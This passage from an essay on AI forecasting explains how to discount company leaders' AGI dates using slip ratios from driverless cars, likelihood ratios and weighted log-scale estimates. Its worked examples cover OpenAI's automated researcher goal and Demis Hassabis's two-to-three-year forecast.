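The AI results of 2025 and 2026 weaken the comparison with driverless cars most for work that AI can do and check on a computer. AI leaders' predicted dates for such work have slipped much less than the dates for driverless cars did. The comparison still partly applies to long tasks that AI has to finish alone, which OpenAI's agents still often can't do. AGI requires both kinds of ability, so its date depends on whichever arrives later. Success in mathematics alone is therefore not a good reason to accept a company's AGI date without discounting it.

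The comparison with driverless cars works better for adoption across the economy. Amodei's forecast about AI-written code was nearly right for Anthropic, by his account, but far too early for most other companies. Waymo took more than five years to get from its first city to its tenth. AI tools should spread faster than robotaxis because they don't need more cars to serve more customers, but AI hasn't yet had a large effect on output or employment. A forecast that AI will transform the economy by 2029 should therefore be pushed back further than a forecast that AGI will exist by then.

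All three premises look strongest for physical work. Robot companies also need investors, their machines have to be safe around people, and each robot has to carry its own computer or rely on a connection to one elsewhere. Brooks cites the head of one humanoid robot company who expects such robots to be in 10% of American homes by 2030. He thinks no technology has spread that fast, and he lists more basic problems, including batteries that last minutes and robots that can't get up after a fall. He expects robot hands to remain far worse than human hands beyond 2036.

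Brooks's own robot company gives him a stake here, but he also has relevant experience, since another company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. In July 2026 he knew of no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its stairs and clutter. He also had not seen a robot that could reliably do even one task such as helping an elderly person out of bed.

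An AGI date that includes this kind of work should therefore be pushed back much further than one limited to intellectual work. Musk's seems to include it, since he defines AGI as AI that beats any human at anything. Even the ratios from driverless cars may be too small for such a date, because Dickmanns had a vehicle driving itself on a motorway decades before Ford and GM named their dates, while the robot companies are naming theirs before anyone has shown that robots can do the basic tasks.

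## Calculating a discount, with worked examples

A listener can discount a company's AGI date by moving it later, giving it less weight, or both. Doing both takes a few minutes with a calculator. Most of the inputs are guesses, but writing them down makes it harder to accept or dismiss a date without deciding why.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the claim and the test for whether it has come true.
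2. Form a prior, which is what one would believe about the date without the company's statement, from forecasts by people with less at stake.
3. Choose a slip ratio to correct the date for lateness, and a spread to reflect how much the error varies.
4. Combine the corrected date with the prior.
5. Vary the inputs and see how far the answer moves.

Some forecasts fail at the first step because they don't define what they predict, and no slip ratio can fix that. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich published nine predictions for the following year in his annual *State of AI Report*, and the last was simply "AGI 2027". *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) points out that Benaich gave no definition of AGI. Benaich does grade his own predictions, and marked only two of the previous year's ten as fully correct. But he could arguably count "AGI 2027" as right already, because of Greg Brockman's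 remark about the AGI era.

### Yes-or-no claims

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will arrive within three years, and then a company leader says it will. Under the listener's original estimate, AGI arrives within three years in 30 of 100 equally likely scenarios and doesn't in the other 70.

The listener has to estimate how likely the leader is to say "within three years" in the 30 scenarios where it's true and in the 70 where it's false. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, the leader says it in 27 of the 30 and 49 of the 70. AGI arrives in time in 27 of those 76 scenarios, so the listener's estimate rises from 30% to only about 36%. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the leader says it in 24 of the 30 and 14 of the 70, and the estimate rises to about 63%.

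The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after the statement = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a leader makes the statement if it's true, divided by the probability that they make it if it's false. Here it is about 1.3 for the first leader and 4 for the second. Only this ratio affects how far the listener should update, so a cautious leader who would say "within three years" 9% of the time when it's true and 7% when it's false moves the listener to 36%, just as the first leader does.

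When a leader nearly always gives an early date, listeners learn more if he stops doing so than if he does it again, though they tend to react when he repeats the forecast. The first leader would decline to say "within three years" in 3 of the 30 scenarios where AGI arrives in time and 21 of the 70 where it doesn't, so if he declines, the estimated chance of AGI arriving in time falls from 30% to about 13%.

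Nobody can measure these probabilities directly. Musk made some version of his full autonomy forecast every year from 2018 onwards, so the probability that he would make it when it was false must have been close to 1. For most AI leaders, a listener has to guess from what the speaker gains by giving a date and would lose if the date were wrong.

### Dates

A stated date needs a different method, which uses the logarithm of the number of years until the event. Slip ratios multiply the forecast wait, and on a logarithmic scale the error is the same size whether an event takes twice as long as forecast or half as long. Logarithms also keep the calculation from putting a future event in the past.

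The spread is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the number of years until the event. A spread of 0.8 around a median of 10 years means roughly a two-thirds chance that the event takes between 4.5 and 22 years. If a forecaster gives the dates by which the event has a 10% and a 90% chance of happening, the spread is ln(years until the later date ÷ years until the earlier date) ÷ 2.56.

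*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave such dates in August for AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo's two dates were 5 and 44 months away, a spread of about 0.85. Eli Lifland's were June 2027 and October 2070, a spread of about 1.5. Their forecasts differ this much even though they work together and use the same model, so a spread below 0.8 for anything as vague as AGI would usually be overconfident.

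A listener can combine the prior with the corrected date by averaging their logarithms, weighting each by its inverse variance (1 divided by the square of its spread). Suppose the prior has a median of 10 years and a spread of 0.8. A leader says AGI is two years away, and the listener chooses a slip ratio of 3 and a spread of 1.0 for the statement.

- The corrected date is 2 × 3 = 6 years away.
- The weights are 1 ÷ 0.8² = 1.56 for the prior and 1 ÷ 1.0² = 1 for the statement, so the prior gets 61% of the total.
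- The natural logarithms of 10 and 6 are 2.30 and 1.79. Their weighted average is 0.61 × 2.30 + 0.39 × 1.79 = 2.10.
- Converting back gives about 8.2 years.

The table shows what happens with other choices.

| Slip ratio | Corrected date | Spread of the statement | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 years | 1.0 | 8.2 years |
| 1.5 | 3 years | 1.0 | 6.3 years |
| 1.5 | 3 years | 0.5 | 4.2 years |
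| Any | Any | Unlimited (worthless statement) | 10 years |

The slip ratio moves the date, and the spread determines how much weight that date gets in the estimate. Halving the ratio from 3 to 1.5 brings the estimate forward by about two years, and so does halving the spread from 1.0 to 0.5. Yet people argue much more about how late company leaders usually are than about how predictable their lateness is. Even with a slip ratio of 1, which makes no correction for lateness, the estimate would be 5.3 years rather than two.

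### OpenAI's automated researcher

OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is one of the more checkable statements by an AI company. OpenAI describes a system that would work under human supervision to advance research on deep learning and alignment. The company will probably judge the result itself, as it did for the research intern, so it helps to set a stricter test now. One possible test is whether the system can carry out most of a research project lasting several months, with people only choosing the topic and checking the conclusions.

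Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the probability of fully automating AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%. Its author had previously estimated about 15%, and warned that these guesses were unstable. OpenAI's goal of supervised research is easier than full automation, which suggests a higher probability, but its deadline is nine months earlier, which suggests a lower one. So 30% is a reasonable prior.

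In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had its intern on time and was making "strong progress" towards the researcher. Suppose the probability of this announcement was 0.9 if OpenAI is going to reach the second goal and 0.5 if it isn't. The second figure is high because the company wrote the definition of an intern and had every reason to claim success, but it isn't higher because OpenAI could have failed to build anything worth calling an intern. The announcement then occurs in 27 of the 30 scenarios where OpenAI reaches the second goal and 35 of the 70 where it doesn't. OpenAI succeeds in 27 of those 62, so the estimate rises from 30% to about 44%.

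The intern and the "strong progress" should be counted together, with a single likelihood ratio, because they appeared in the same post, from people who had decided to publish good news, and one was very likely to accompany the other.

The November figures Udinmwen reported are less encouraging, because OpenAI's agents still couldn't finish most two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. If results like these are twice as likely when OpenAI is going to miss its goal as when it is going to meet it, the estimate falls back to about 28%. Someone impressed by how fast the agents improved earlier in the year might think the results equally likely either way and stay at 44%.

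The prior matters more than any of this. Starting from 15%, the September announcement raises the estimate to 24%. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an even more capable system would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They meant an AI that a company would rather keep, even if it had to fire all its researchers, than give up and employ the world's best researchers instead. For someone who took a prior of 60% from that forecast, the same announcement would raise the estimate to 73%.

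Slip ratios provide a rough check. Altman gave the March 2028 date in October 2025, 29 months ahead. AI leaders' short-range forecasts have typically taken 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as stated to come true. At that rate, the researcher would arrive between about September 2028 and March 2029, which is consistent with an estimate a little below 50% for the chance of meeting the original deadline.

### Hassabis's two to three years

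Demis Hassabis's AGI date is much less clearly defined. News reports of his October interview describe AGI in two different ways. Kanchwala adds that Hassabis proposed an "Einstein Test" for AGI, which would be a demanding standard if he adopted it as the definition. The calculation below uses the definition behind the best available prior, which may differ slightly from what Hassabis meant.

The prior comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts and superforecasters who answer questions about AI every month. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May. AGI here meant a commercially available system that beats a top-10% professional at 90% or more of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave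 an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming they would, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

News reports would probably shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", omitting the one-in-five chance that it doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying the panel's probabilities by 80% to account for that chance gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A median of 30 years from December 2026 and a spread of 1.0 match all these figures to within two percentage points, so the panel's overall median is about 2056.

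The panel's median of 30 years is probably too long, because similar forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. The panel was asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and every group's median answer was between three and four hours. Anthropic's Mythos model was measured at just over three hours before the survey closed. In 2025, Todd, a panel member, forecast that AI would score 23% on the coding test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, which was well above the panel's average. AI reached 53% a year before that deadline. The panel also answered about four months before OpenAI published its AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Halving the panel's median to 15 years seems fair, though it's only a judgment. Progress on tests has been faster than halving would imply, but AGI requires more than high test scores.

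Hassabis's own date is on average 2.5 years away, and a slip ratio of 2 moves it to five years away. That ratio is higher than AI leaders' ratios on short forecasts and at the low end for driverless-car companies. A spread of 1.0 means the true ratio has about a two-thirds chance of falling between 0.7 and 5.4. The range is wide because his date depends on research with an unknown result, there is no agreed test for whether it has been met, and he would lose little if it were wrong.

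With equal spreads, the combined estimate is the square root of 15 × 5, or 8.7 years, which gives a date of mid-2035. The next table varies the prior and the slip ratio. Its last row uses a Metaculus median of August 2032, taken from an undated copy on Longterm Wiki. The Metaculus question defined AGI differently.

| Prior median | Slip ratio 1.4 | Slip ratio 2 | Slip ratio 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
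| 30 years (LEAP) | 10.2 years | 12.2 years | 16.2 years |
| 15 years (LEAP, halved) | 7.2 years | 8.7 years | 11.5 years |
| 5.7 years (Metaculus) | 4.5 years | 5.3 years | 7.1 years |

The estimate is about 1.6 times as long with the highest slip ratio as with the lowest, and 2.3 times as long with the longest prior as with the shortest. So most of the disagreement would remain even if we knew exactly how late company leaders tend to be.

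Some people already expect AGI sooner than Hassabis does. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. For anyone who agrees with them, averaging in Hassabis's corrected date would move their AGI forecast later.

### Mistakes that change the answer

Suppose two other leaders agree with Hassabis, and each of their dates also comes to five years after correction. Treating all three forecasts as independent would triple the weight on five years and cut the estimate from 8.7 years to 6.6. But the leaders read the same research, hire from one another and need the same investors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, their forecasts count as about 1.15 independent ones, and the estimate falls only to 8.3 years.

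Outside forecasters can also depend on a single source. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people reconsidering their timelines in response. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest single influence on their new forecast. Counting each of these people's views as separate evidence would mostly mean counting METR's estimate several times.

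Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely endorsed METR's findings but came to think people were reacting too quickly. He objects that faster automation of AI research doesn't show that the resulting AI will beat experts in every other field, where it may lack data to learn from. If he's right, METR's report should affect the forecast for OpenAI's researcher much more than the forecast for AGI.

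Another mistake is to treat hype as evidence that AGI is far away. If a leader would say "within three years" whatever the facts, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a 30% prior stays at 30%. The estimate should fall only if the leader is more likely to make the claim when it's false. That may be the case, since Rogers and Stocken found that struggling companies made more optimistic profit forecasts when outsiders couldn't easily check them. But even if the probability of the leader making the claim is 0.7 when it's true and 0.8 when it's false, the estimate falls only to 27%. A listener who goes from 30% to 5% because a chief executive sounds like a salesman makes a much bigger error than people who listen to salesmen usually do.

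Discounting only the companies' dates is a related mistake. In the Hassabis example, applying a slip ratio of 2 to his date but leaving the panel's date unchanged gives 12.2 years instead of 8.7. The panel's errors are as well documented as the companies', but its dates have mostly been too late rather than too early.

It's also easy to count company views twice, because the prior may already include them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, some of them from industry. Of the 277 who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 57 were from industry. Removing them would probably change little, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic difference between their forecasts and those of other experts. The bigger problem is that everyone on the panel could read what company leaders were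 saying. According to 澎湃新闻, Hassabis said in April 2026, the month the survey opened, that there was a very good chance of AGI within five years.

Only the change in his view since then is new, so his October date should get less weight than a first forecast would. Raising its spread from 1.0 to 2.0 cuts its share of the weight from a half to a fifth, and the estimate becomes 12 years. This may discount his date too much, because nobody knows how much the panel relied on him. But 8.7 years is probably a little early, because that estimate treats his whole view as new.

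The last mistake is to blame promoters' bias for delays caused by a technology's difficulty. The driverless-car companies took perhaps 2.5 times as long as they forecast. Paul Christiano, who had nothing to sell, forecast an event that took 1.4 times as long as he expected. If that 1.4 reflects how much harder driving was than a reasonable outsider expected, the companies' bias accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8 (2.5 ÷ 1.4). The split is crude because Christiano was forecasting a different event. Still, someone who expects AI leaders to be as biased as car executives were, but doesn't expect AGI to be surprisingly hard, should use a slip ratio nearer 1.8 than 2.5.

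Fast progress can also hide a bias. Events in AI leaders' short-range forecasts have taken about 1.3 times as long as predicted, which makes the leaders look far more honest than the car executives. But suppose the same events took only 0.7 times as long as outsiders predicted. The leaders would then be too optimistic relative to outsiders by a factor of about 1.9 (1.3 ÷ 0.7), much like the car companies, and the bias would show again if progress slowed.

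### Preparing for an early date that is probably wrong

Even if the best estimate for AGI is 2035, it can make sense to prepare earlier. Suppose a government agency could spend $10 million on a contingency plan that would prevent $500 million of damage if AGI arrived by October 2029, the later end of Hassabis's range, and would be useless otherwise. The plan is worth its cost if the chance of AGI by then is more than 10 ÷ 500, or 2%.

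The 8.7-year estimate formally has a spread of 0.7, which implies about a 6% chance by October 2029. At 6%, the plan prevents $30 million of damage on average, three times its cost. With the panel's unhalved prior, the chance is about 2%, so the average damage prevented is close to the plan's cost and the agency could reasonably decide either way. With the Metaculus prior, the chance is about 19%.

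The true chance may be higher than 6%, because the formula always produces a narrower spread than either input had, even when the inputs disagree. A prior of 15 years and a corrected date of five years are far apart, which should make a listener less certain. Keeping the spread at 1.0 raises the chance to about 14%. This hardly matters to someone who wants a single best date, but it strengthens the case for preparing early.

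How soon the agency has to decide also depends on how long the plan takes to set up. If it takes two years, the agency has to start by October 2027 to be ready in time, and waiting to see whether Hassabis repeats his date would use up much of the time before then. If it takes a month, the agency can wait to see whether he does.

More drastic measures take a higher probability or a bigger potential loss to justify. Lifland and colleagues want AI companies to pause together while governments negotiate an international agreement, because they don't think companies are on course to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. A pause would also delay medical research and other benefits. But if it prevented a large enough loss, someone who saw a 10% chance of such a system arriving in 2027 could support a pause for the same reasons as someone who saw a 60% chance.

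It can also make sense to ignore an early date if acting on a wrong forecast would do more harm than ignoring a correct one. Hospitals that had stopped training radiologists after Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast would have been short of them for years, because radiologists take a long time to train. If he had been right, hospitals that kept training them would only have wasted some training. A hospital would therefore have needed to be very confident in Hinton's date before acting on it, whereas a 2% chance is enough for the agency to act.

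If the agency buys its plan when the chance of AGI by October 2029 is 6%, there is about a 94% chance that it won't need the plan by then. AGI failing to arrive by that date wouldn't show that the money was wasted, just as a year without a fire doesn't show that a household shouldn't have bought insurance.
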